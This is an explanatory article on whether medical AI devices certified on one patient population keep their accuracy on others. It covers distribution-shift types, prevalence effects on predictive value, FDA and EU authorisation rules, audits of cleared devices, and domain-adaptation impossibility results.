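# Certifying that a medical AI device will work on populations unlike its training data

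## Distribution shift and the measures of a device's accuracy

Many medical devices now contain a trained model. Developers fit the model to examples of patients whose true condition they know. The software then takes in a new patient's X-ray, photograph or blood results and returns a score, a label or an outline. A regulator authorises the device for an indication for use (a condition, a kind of patient and a setting) based on evidence from a particular set of patients. Doctors then use it on other patients. If those patients differ from the earlier ones in ways that are relevant to the model, its accuracy may differ too. Statisticians call this difference between the patient groups distribution shift. Certifying a device loosely means stating how well it works and having evidence for the statement. The difficulty is determining how far that statement applies beyond the patients in the test.

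### A classifier that changes hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two chest X-ray classifiers on radiographs from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then ran both, unchanged, on radiographs from Stanford Hospital in California and two hospitals in Hanoi. These were research models, not authorised devices, but they work the same way. The model scores each finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid in the lungs (edema), and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The thresholds in this study came from NIH data.

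Five measures describe how well scores and flags agree with the reference standard, which is the best available determination of a patient's true condition:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the device flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the device leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition.
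- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Coin-tossing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. No threshold enters into it.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated device gives a 10% risk, about 10% have the condition.

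The models' AUCs remained high at the other hospitals. For one model, a convolutional network (a long-established design for image models), the average AUC over the eight findings that the NIH and Stanford labels share fell only from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi, its average AUC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893, perhaps because the labels there were cleaner. But at the NIH threshold, the same network's sensitivity for edema fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where it caught about one of the 121 radiographs showing edema. Its AUC for edema at Stanford was still above 0.82. Both results are possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Patients with edema still tended to score higher than those without it, but nearly all patients with edema now scored below the threshold. For atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), however, the other model's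 sensitivity rose from 0.495 to 0.700.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Let X stand for the input, here the image, and Y for the true condition, 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. The distribution P(X, Y) gives how often each combination of image and condition occurs in a population. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y)

The left-hand version of this formula multiplies how common each image is by the probability of disease given that image. The right-hand version multiplies the prevalence, P(Y), by how often sick or healthy patients produce such an image. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

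Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans and has learned mostly from older patients. In a clinic with younger patients, the brains differ in size and appearance, though a radiologist would still draw the same outline on the same scan. The model's accuracy can still fall, because the new mix may contain more of the scans on which it is weak, and there is no guarantee for kinds of scan that the training data lacked.

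*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts a new scanner among the common causes of covariate shift, while Castro and colleagues classify it separately, as acquisition shift, because the anatomy is the same and only the image of it has changed. The separate category seems safer, because a poorer scanner can hide a lesion, and a clean-looking image then no longer implies the same probability of disease.

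Prevalence shift changes P(Y) and leaves P(X | Y) alone. Heart attacks are a familiar case, which van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, uses: they are rarer among people who bring chest pain to a general practitioner than among those referred to an acute cardiac centre. If heart attacks look the same on the electrocardiogram in both places, and so do the harmless causes of chest pain, only the prevalence has moved. The probability of disease for a given input then moves as well, but by an amount that Bayes' rule fixes exactly:

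new odds of disease = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

Concept shift is any change in P(Y | X) that a change in prevalence cannot explain. It can come from the labels, as when two hospitals grade the same disease on slightly different scales, or from the patients. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with software that scores chest X-rays for tuberculosis from 0 to 1. A 2% chance of a positive sputum test corresponded to a score of 0.52 among women under 40 and 0.89 among women 40 and over. Prevalence is unlikely to explain the difference, because tuberculosis was about equally common in the two age groups (0.7% and 0.8%), at least with both sexes counted together. Older people more often had abnormal X-rays, probably because other lung diseases were more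 common among them, so a middling score was weaker evidence of tuberculosis.

Real changes of population combine all of these. From NIH to Stanford, the share of test radiographs with an enlarged heart rose from about 2.5% to 31%, and median age rose from 48 to 62. The share of images taken from front to back, the usual view for patients too ill to stand, rose from 38% to 84% (the Stanford records give age and view for only 202 of the 720 radiographs). Software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while the Stanford labels were the consensus of several radiologists. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), every competing method scored higher on the external chest X-ray set than on the internal one. The two sets differed in prevalence, case mix, view, resolution and brightness at once, and the organisers declined to attribute the gap to the hospital alone.

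The population differences that people think of first may not have the largest effect on accuracy. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), a skin-lesion model trained on cancers had an accuracy of 0.62 on data like its training data and 0.21 on unfamiliar skin conditions, while the gaps between skin tones ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across the models compared.

Telling the types of shift apart matters because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that a light recalibration of the outputs often corrects for a prevalence shift but can badly damage calibration if the images have changed instead.

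### How prevalence changes what a flag is worth

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC all depend on P(X | Y), that is, on how the device scores sick and healthy patients separately. Calibration depends on P(Y | X). Van Amsterdam concludes that a pure prevalence shift disrupts calibration but does not change sensitivity, specificity or AUC, and that under a pure covariate shift a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, though its AUC may rise or fall. The logic is sound, but the accompanying empirical check includes little data on diagnostic models, with 16 validations of 11 models compared with more than 1,100 validations of prognostic models.

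In the Stanford result, therefore, a higher prevalence of edema cannot by itself have lowered sensitivity from 0.424 to 0.008, so either the images or the labels must have changed as well.

Positive predictive value behaves differently, since it counts the sick and the healthy together:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

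The share of a device's flags that are correct changes with prevalence, even when the device stays the same. If a device with sensitivity and specificity both 0.90 is used on 1,000 people at a prevalence of 10%, it flags 90 of the 100 sick people and 90 of the 900 healthy people, so half of its flags are correct. At a prevalence of 1%, it flags 9 of the 10 sick people and 99 of the 990 healthy people, so only 9 of its 108 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

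In an early and much-cited study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the radiographs were labeled as pneumonia. They then tested it at NIH, where 1.2% were, and in an Indiana network, where 1.0% were. They reset the threshold each time to keep sensitivity at about 95%. Predictive value was 48% at Mount Sinai, 1.4% at NIH and 1.1% in Indiana. Lower prevalence explains most of the drop. With Mount Sinai's specificity of 0.432 and NIH's prevalence of 1.2%, the formula gives a predictive value of about 2.0%. The further drop to 1.4% comes from specificity, which fell to 0.175 at NIH.

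### Why sensitivity can change too

A device's sensitivity and specificity can change in a new population, because the sick patients there are often sick in different ways from those the device was tested on. A new hospital therefore can't assume that it need only adjust for its own prevalence.

Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a commercial chest X-ray product at the University of Tokyo Hospital, with CT scans as the reference standard. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The software's sensitivity was 97.4% for large ones (over 35 mm on CT), 44.9% for small ones and 61.0% overall. The overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the hospital's mix of cases, which works out to roughly three large for every seven small. The same software would have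 had an overall sensitivity of about 84% if three quarters of the cases had been large, and about 50% if one in ten had been.

Doctors have known this pattern since the 1970s as the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain it by noting that most diseases are a matter of degree. A cut-off on a continuum, such as blood sugar, separates sick from healthy, and every test measures the underlying quantity with some error. A small error doesn't change the result for people far from the cut-off, but it can misclassify those close to it. A population with milder disease has more of its sick people near the cut-off, so the test misses more of them. In their simulation, lowering the average of the underlying quantity reduced prevalence and sensitivity and raised specificity, with changes of about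 30% in each.

A test's sensitivity and specificity can vary with the population in which they are measured. In one worked example, a general practitioner considers a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have such an infection. One study compared patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from the orthopaedic clinic and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%, so a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. Another study tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lowers the chance to 50%. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, so correcting for prevalence does not remove the difference.

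Distribution shift can change AUC too. In *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*, X-ray software reached an AUC of 0.78 to 0.82 for lesions in people without symptoms. The AUC rose to between 0.86 and 0.89 when the researchers counted only the lesions that sputum tests eventually confirmed, which tended to be larger.

### Three claims that "certified" can make

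A statement such as "certified at 90% sensitivity" is incomplete without a description of the patients it applies to. It can mean at least three different things, each of which requires different evidence.

The most modest claim about a device's accuracy is an estimate for one named population. The Stanford AUC of 0.824 is an example. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.794 to 0.853, accounts only for chance in which Stanford patients were sampled. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, call a single test at an outside hospital "only a snapshot". Applying the figure elsewhere requires an argument that the two settings are alike in the relevant respects. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, add that neither the size of a dataset nor its demographic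 balance is enough by itself to show this.

Estimating accuracy at a typical new site requires tests at many sites, to measure how much the results vary between them. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result at a new site should fall, was 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, the interval was 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model might see under a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many. Such an interval assumes that the new site resembles the tested sites about as much as they resemble each other. It describes sites in general and, by design, allows a few to fall outside it.

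A bound for every population in a defined set states, with a given confidence, that performance is at least a certain level in each of them, including the least favourable. The set must be restricted because, as Castro and colleagues note, performance "can be arbitrarily poor" if the new population may differ from the old one in any way, and then only a trivial bound exists. Even the simple device from the prevalence example supports a bound over a restricted set. Predictive value rises with prevalence, so if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, it is at least 8.3% in every population whose prevalence is 1% or more. This set contains only populations that differ only in prevalence. The bound doesn't cover a clinic with a prevalence of 5% whose patients have milder disease, because sensitivity there may be well under 0.90.

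## What a marketing authorisation certifies

A marketing authorisation gives a company permission to sell a device for a stated indication. The regulator relies on a measurement, reported with a confidence interval, of the device's accuracy in the patients the company tested. It also relies on a judgement, which has no confidence interval, that those patients adequately represent everyone else the indication covers.

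In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to authorise a device for marketing. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies assess most devices that contain a trained model, and national authorities supervise the notified bodies.

### A device goes through US review

Suppose a company has built software that looks for pneumothorax on chest X-rays. It begins by writing the indication for use, perhaps "to flag chest X-rays of adults that may show a pneumothorax, so that a radiologist reads them sooner". The FDA judges the rest of the application against that sentence. The route to market depends on the device's risk, which US law grades from class I (lowest) to class III (highest), and on whether anything like it is already on sale:

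- In a 510(k), which takes its name from a section of the statute, the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, the predicate. The intended use must be the same. If the technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the old one.
- The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The company has to show on the device's own evidence that it is reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new type of device, usually with binding rules called special controls. Later products of that type can go through 510(k).
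- Premarket approval (PMA) is for class III devices. The company must supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness for the device itself.

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the FDA authorised up to 2023. Of these, 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through PMA. In its 2025 draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA confirms that an AI device can be equivalent to a non-AI predicate with the same intended use.

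Special controls can directly address a model's failures. On 30 November 2026 the FDA published the final order for software that analyses images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. The special controls have applied since December 2023 and cover risks including algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026).

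The company with the pneumothorax software now gathers a test set of X-rays that its developers have never seen, and keeps it from them. Several radiologists, who do not know the software's output, decide which X-rays show a pneumothorax, and their verdict becomes the reference standard. Before anyone runs the software on these images, the company writes down the endpoint (the quantity used to judge success), the pass mark and the statistical analysis.

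In this example, the endpoint is sensitivity, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must lie above 80%. The test set contains 200 X-rays with a pneumothorax. If the software flags 180 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, with an interval from about 85% to 93%, and it passes. If it flags 168, its sensitivity is 84%, but the interval runs from about 78% to 88%, and it fails. The FDA generally does not accept a primary analysis based on the estimate alone. A real application would also include a pass mark for specificity.

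For software that helps a doctor interpret an image, the main test is usually a reader study, in which doctors read the same cases with and without the device. The result depends on the sample of doctors as well as the sample of patients. A hospital's radiologists may have less experience than those in the study, and comparing the patients would not reveal this difference.

Finally, the company writes the labelling, the information that accompanies the device. The FDA recommends that it include the source and size of the test data, the study sites, the accuracy with confidence intervals, the results in important subgroups and the known limitations, such as training data that contained only a few patients with a rare form of the disease. Once the FDA clears the software, hospitals across the country can use it on any patient within the indication, and the clearance does not require them to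 repeat the test on their own patients.

### What the FDA recommends in its draft guidance

The draft guidance is the FDA's fullest public account of the evidence it wants for AI devices. It is not binding and would not become binding in its final form. In the guidance, "should" means that the FDA recommends something, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way. According to MedTech Dive (2026), Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, put the point more strongly at a conference in April 2026, saying that developers are required to train their algorithms on data reflecting the intended-use population and should validate them in that population.

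The FDA recommends that test data come "in general" from sites that took no part in development. It considers a single site generally inadequate for judging whether the data represent the intended-use population, and gives "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites", or health systems, as an example of what may be appropriate. Three is a small number for measuring how much results vary between sites, and the FDA does not present it as a minimum. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* found a public record of where the study took place for only 127 of the 691 devices, and those 127 had a median of four sites.

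Under the FDA's draft guidance, manufacturers should also explain how their data represent the intended-use population, including disease severity and subtypes, other illnesses, age, sex, race and ethnicity, and the equipment and settings that produced the data. If some of this information is missing, they can explain why and justify using the data without it. Manufacturers using data from abroad should compare foreign patients and medical practice with those in the United States, and AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices. The guidance therefore addresses a change of population as a source of error mainly when a device is tested on foreign patients but intended for American ones. A move from a university hospital in Boston to a rural clinic in Mississippi falls under the general advice to use diverse sites.

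The draft calls for results by subgroup, including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, site and equipment. Each subgroup needs "reasonable numbers" of patients, enough to give the results some meaning, but it need not be large enough for a firm statistical conclusion unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. Poor accuracy in a subgroup may still affect the decision. The FDA notes that it could make the device unsafe for those patients and so narrow the intended-use population. It adds that disclosing a significant risk to them may not be an adequate remedy by itself.

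The FDA also warns about software that rejects poor-quality images before the model analyses them, because the rejected images may be the difficult ones. Suppose a device rejects 10% of the X-rays that show a disease and flags 95% of the remainder. Its reported sensitivity is 95%. If it would have missed every rejected case, its sensitivity across all the X-rays that show the disease is 85.5%. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and making this worst-case calculation. At a hospital with older scanners, the share could be much larger, and the sensitivity for accepted images alone would not show it.

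The draft's passage on validation has one sentence on robustness. It says manufacturers should assess how the model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk those changes carry. The draft does not list the changes or say how much accuracy a device may lose.

The document dates from 7 January 2025 and was still a draft at the start of December 2026. The FDA put the final version on its B-list for fiscal year 2026, which *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as documents that the device centre intends to publish "as resources permit". The final version is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, as *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October. Its title may change, because federal agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial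 intelligence" under an executive order that the FDA has begun to follow (FDA, 2026). In late October, the RAPS newsletter *This Week at FDA* covered a senator's draft bill that would give the FDA new authority to oversee AI.

### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also starts from the device's intended purpose, as stated by the manufacturer. The manufacturer carries out a clinical evaluation, a planned and continuing process of collecting and assessing clinical data on the device's safety, performance and benefit when used as intended. Under Article 61, the manufacturer specifies and justifies how much clinical evidence is enough. For most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, a notified body then reviews the evaluation and issues the certificate.

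A European manufacturer can rely on data from another company's device only if the two devices are equivalent in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics. Clinical equivalence includes a similar severity and stage of disease, and a population similar in age, anatomy and physiology. These criteria come closer to describing a distribution of patients than the American requirement of the same intended use. But they compare the populations of two devices, so a hospital in Porto cannot use them to judge whether its own patients resemble those on whom either device was tested.

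The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties specific to trained models. It classes a medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment and either is an AI system or has one as a safety component. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the manufacturer intends the system to be used. As far as the intended purpose requires, they must also take account of the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use.

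The EU AI Act's requirement that data suit the setting where a system will be used addresses the problem of unfamiliar populations more directly than any other European or American provision. Its force depends on how narrowly the manufacturer describes that setting. A certified device can be sold in all 27 member states, so a manufacturer might describe the setting as "hospitals in the European Union", though those hospitals differ greatly in their equipment and patients. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet the requirement if its developer trained and tested it on data reflecting the intended setting, but the Act has no formula for deciding when data reflect a setting well enough.

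Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The manufacturer must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, which the Act says can be achieved through measures such as backup systems and fail-safe plans. Those measures help when a server crashes or a file is damaged, but they would do little when a model works as designed on patients whose disease is milder than in its training data. The Act also directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that the legislators knew these were lacking.

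In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, which treats the two laws as complementary. A manufacturer can prepare one set of technical documents and go through one assessment, in which the notified body checks the requirements of both laws. The guidance helps manufacturers organise their evidence but sets no numerical standard for representative data or robustness.

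None of the AI Act's high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, kept the duties for devices but postponed them to 2 August 2028. Until then, marketing authorisation depends mainly on the clinical evaluation under the Medical Device Regulation.

### What a claim of robustness has to name

In both systems, manufacturers can describe a device as robust without saying enough for anyone to check the claim. A checkable version would be a bound over a defined set of populations, stated relative to the test result:

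for every population Q in a stated set, accuracy in Q ≥ accuracy in the test population − tolerance

The claim would need to specify the shifts it covers, a metric such as sensitivity at a fixed threshold, a tolerance (the largest acceptable loss in that metric), and a level of confidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that sensitivity falls by no more than three percentage points when the brightness of an X-ray changes by up to 10%. A hospital could test that claim, and would know from its wording that it doesn't cover a change in the patients.

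Whether a model counts as robust can depend on the choice of metric and tolerance. At Stanford, the chest X-ray model that Chapagai and colleagues tested still ranked edema cases well but flagged almost none of them. A manufacturer that defined robustness by AUC could have presented this as a good result. The model's average AUC fell by 0.033, which would satisfy a tolerance of 0.05 but fail one of 0.02.

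Not specifying which shifts to test probably has the largest effect. A developer can rotate, darken or blur a stored image in an afternoon, but can't so easily turn an image of severe disease into a realistic image of mild disease. The FDA mentions rotation, lighting and random noise as disturbances to which image models may be sensitive, especially when the images come from an ordinary phone camera. If manufacturers choose which changes are "reasonably foreseeable", they are likely to run the easy tests instead of testing on different patients, even though a change of patients is just as foreseeable.

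### Why an indication is easier to certify

Part of the explanation is statistical. A company chooses the size of its test set to give the device a good chance of meeting the endpoint across the whole sample. In the earlier example, the software flagged 180 of 200 X-rays with a pneumothorax. Suppose 20 of those X-rays came from patients with emphysema, a lung disease that can resemble a pneumothorax, and the software flagged 14 of them. Sensitivity in this group is 70%, with an interval from about 48% to 85%, which includes both serious failure and values above the 80% pass mark. The device still passes because the other 180 X-rays make up most of the sample. At a hospital for lung disease, where patients with emphysema could make up half the cases, the expected sensitivity would be about 81% if the estimates for both groups are right.

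An indication also specifies the disease far more exactly than the mix of cases. "Adults with suspected pneumothorax", for example, doesn't specify how many have a large one. The overall sensitivity of the software that Nakamura and colleagues tested in Tokyo depends heavily on the mix of large and small pneumothoraces, yet hospitals with very different mixes would all be within the indication. A regulator could put the expected mix on the label, but few hospitals know their own mix, and it changes over time.

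The 510(k) route judges a new device against a predicate, so if both perform badly in patients who have had chest surgery, the comparison will not reveal the problem. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of the devices it covers relied on similarity with no reported clinical test, 68.6% had a retrospective analysis of clinical data, and 8.6% had a formal clinical trial. A device cleared on similarity can itself become a predicate, so a gap in the evidence can pass from one product to the next.

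There is no pass mark for unseen populations. The rules allow companies to run extra tests but give them little reason to do so. A company that tested its software at a fourth hospital and found a sensitivity of 70% would have to explain that result to the FDA, but it would have nothing to explain if it had stopped after three hospitals.

### Why regulators do not ask for more

The main reason is the burden of gathering evidence. US law requires the FDA to request only the information it needs and to consider the least burdensome way of getting it. The burden grows quickly when a disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a company that recruits patients as they arrive must examine about 20,000 people to find 200 who are sick. To find 200 sick patients from a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population, it must examine about 200,000, assuming the disease is equally common in that subgroup.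 Companies avoid much of this work by picking sick patients out of archives, but archives also contain few cases of a rare disease in a small subgroup.

Delay also harms patients, who cannot benefit from a device while it waits for another study. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework, whether too strict or too lax, could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber is an industry lobby and was responding to the FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI (FDA, 2026), so its view of other devices may differ in detail. *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025) reports that two trade associations had already objected that the 2025 draft partly repeats existing guidance. The argument about access is strongest where patients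 would otherwise have no specialist, and weaker for populations missing from the test, because nobody has measured the benefit to them.

Regulators also demand more of riskier devices. A device that only changes the order in which a radiologist reads X-rays can do less harm than one that sends patients home without a doctor's review, so it seems reasonable to ask for less evidence about it. The FDA intends to choose the specific tests for each device according to its risk. But the risk may itself depend on the population. In a clinic with no radiologist on duty, staff may treat an unflagged X-ray as normal.

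The FDA accepts that testing before sale may not control every risk, because patients, diseases and data change afterwards, and manufacturers cannot fully control the settings where their devices are used. It recommends that manufacturers monitor accuracy after sale, and it can make a monitoring plan a special control for a De Novo device or a condition of a PMA. It generally does not require manufacturers to submit a plan for a 510(k) unless the special controls for that type of device include one. Manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. But if a model misses more cases in one clinic than in another, the manufacturer may never report it, because someone has to notice the missed cases first.

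### The evidence behind authorised devices

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) audited every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The audit drew on trial identifiers from the FDA's summary pages, entries in the ClinicalTrials.gov registry and a search of the medical literature. It found registered trials for 34 devices, or 2.5%. Of these, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose primary endpoint was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function in daily life.

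Of the 34 trials, 25 enrolled no more than 500 people, 23 took place only in the United States, and only nine reported any subgroup analysis. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but just three of the trials.

The 2.5% figure understates the share of devices with any clinical evidence, because companies often test imaging software on stored scans and have little reason to register such studies as trials. *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports that 505 of 903 devices (55.9%) had a clinical performance study available when the FDA cleared them. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered studies and companies' internal work, and that they had no comparison group of devices without AI. They also describe all 34 trials as prospective, although their table lists four as retrospective. A device that saves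 lives at the hospitals in its trial could still miss most cases at another hospital, because an outcome trial is not a test of transfer.

As a remedy, they propose prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and outcome trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. They justify 500 by noting that most current trials are smaller, but they don't calculate how many patients a trial needs. If 10% of 500 patients have the disease, a subgroup of 50 would include about five who have it.

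Recalls give some indication of what happens after clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It used the FDA's public summaries to classify each device's reported validation as absent, retrospective or prospective. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recall events between them. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general.

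Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. The odds ratio for publicly traded companies was larger, at 5.9. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors' pressure for early launches may contribute, but the study was not designed to show why. It also leaves out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls, and its follow-up of devices cleared after 2022 was short.

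Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, or clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data. But their figures show little sign that prospective testing does better than retrospective testing. Among recalled devices, those with prospective validation averaged 2.0 recalls and those with retrospective validation 1.9, compared with 3.4 for devices with neither. The recall categories are also too coarse to identify a population shift, because a "diagnostic error" could come from a programming fault that affects every patient or from using a model on patients unlike those it was tested on.

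## Why a test result may not hold in a new population

Suppose a company wants to know how accurate its device will be at a hospital that took no part in the test. Establishing each patient's true condition there is slow and expensive, but the hospital can usually supply thousands of X-rays without diagnoses. The company also has the labelled X-rays from its original test. A short proof shows that no algorithm can calculate the device's accuracy at the new hospital from these two sets of X-rays without an assumption about how the two hospitals are related.

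### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose 20% of the new hospital's X-rays show a faint pattern at the base of the lungs that never occurs in the labelled data. In world A, every patient with this pattern has pneumonia. In world B, the pattern is an old scar, and none of these patients has pneumonia. The two worlds are otherwise the same.

1. The labelled and unlabelled X-rays follow the same distributions in both worlds, because the worlds differ only in diagnoses that the company doesn't have.
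2. Every procedure calculates its answer from those data. It therefore gives the same answer in both worlds or, if it involves chance, the same answers with the same probabilities.
3. Whatever the device outputs for an X-ray with the pattern is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 20%, so in one of them the error rate is at least 10%.

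A certificate has to be valid in whichever world is real. If the device labels every X-ray with the pattern as pneumonia, its error rate in world B is at least 20%, so a valid upper bound can't be lower than that. The company would have to state the same bound in world A, where the device may make no mistakes. Collecting a million more unlabelled X-rays would not change this.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved a version of this for algorithms that train a classifier. They placed the two populations on alternating points of a line, so close together that simple comparisons of the inputs show almost no difference. For any algorithm and any amount of data, true conditions can then be assigned to the new population so that the algorithm has at least an even chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

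Covariate shift holds throughout the construction because no input occurs in both populations, so none can have different outcome probabilities in the two. This also applies to medical images, since no two patients have identical X-rays. A hospital can therefore learn little about a new image by assuming that the same image means the same thing everywhere, unless someone also specifies which images count as similar.

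An assumption is still needed when the populations overlap more. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) showed that even with perfect knowledge of the old population and of the new population's inputs, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new population can be determined only if the assumptions fix P(Y | X) there, the probability of each label given the input. Assuming covariate shift or prevalence shift can do this, but the two assumptions give different accuracy figures.

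For example, suppose a device flags every X-ray with a shadow. At the first hospital 20% of patients are sick, and a shadow appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, so 32% of all X-rays have one. At the second hospital, 50% do. That figure is compatible with both of these situations:

| At the second hospital | If only the mix of images changed | If only the prevalence changed |
|---|---|---|
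| Patients who are sick | 28% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 80% |
| Error rate | 28% | 20% |

The second hospital's unlabelled X-rays can't show which column is correct, because they are the same in both.

This doesn't mean that devices usually fail in new places. Medical knowledge often rules out one of the worlds, and a few confirmed diagnoses among patients with the unfamiliar pattern would quickly distinguish world A from world B. But someone has to supply that knowledge or those diagnoses. No test could establish that a device will maintain its performance under any circumstances, yet that is how an international standard adopted in the EU describes robustness, according to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025).

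### A bound with a term nobody can observe

If some classifier works well in both populations, the old error rate does limit the new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result. Let H be the set of classifiers that a training method could produce, and h any one of them. Then:

error in new population ≤ error in old population + ½d + λ

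The old error can be measured from labelled patients. The divergence d compares the inputs of the two populations. Each pair of classifiers in H disagrees on some share of the patients in each population, and d is twice the largest difference between those two shares for any pair. It ranges from 0 to 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in H could achieve.

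The proof uses h*, the classifier that achieves this lowest total. Whenever h is wrong about a new patient, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. By the definition of d, the share of patients on whom they disagree is at most ½d higher among the new patients than among the old. Among the old patients, that share is at most the sum of their two error rates, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

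Nobody can calculate λ without knowing the true conditions of patients in the new population. Suppose two hospitals see exactly the same mix of X-rays but would give opposite labels to 15% of them. The divergence is zero, so comparing the unlabelled images would reveal no problem. Yet λ is at least 0.15, because any classifier must disagree with one of the hospitals on each of those images. Ben-David and colleagues state that their bound is relative to λ, so it is useful mainly to someone who already has reason to believe that a single classifier would work well for both populations.

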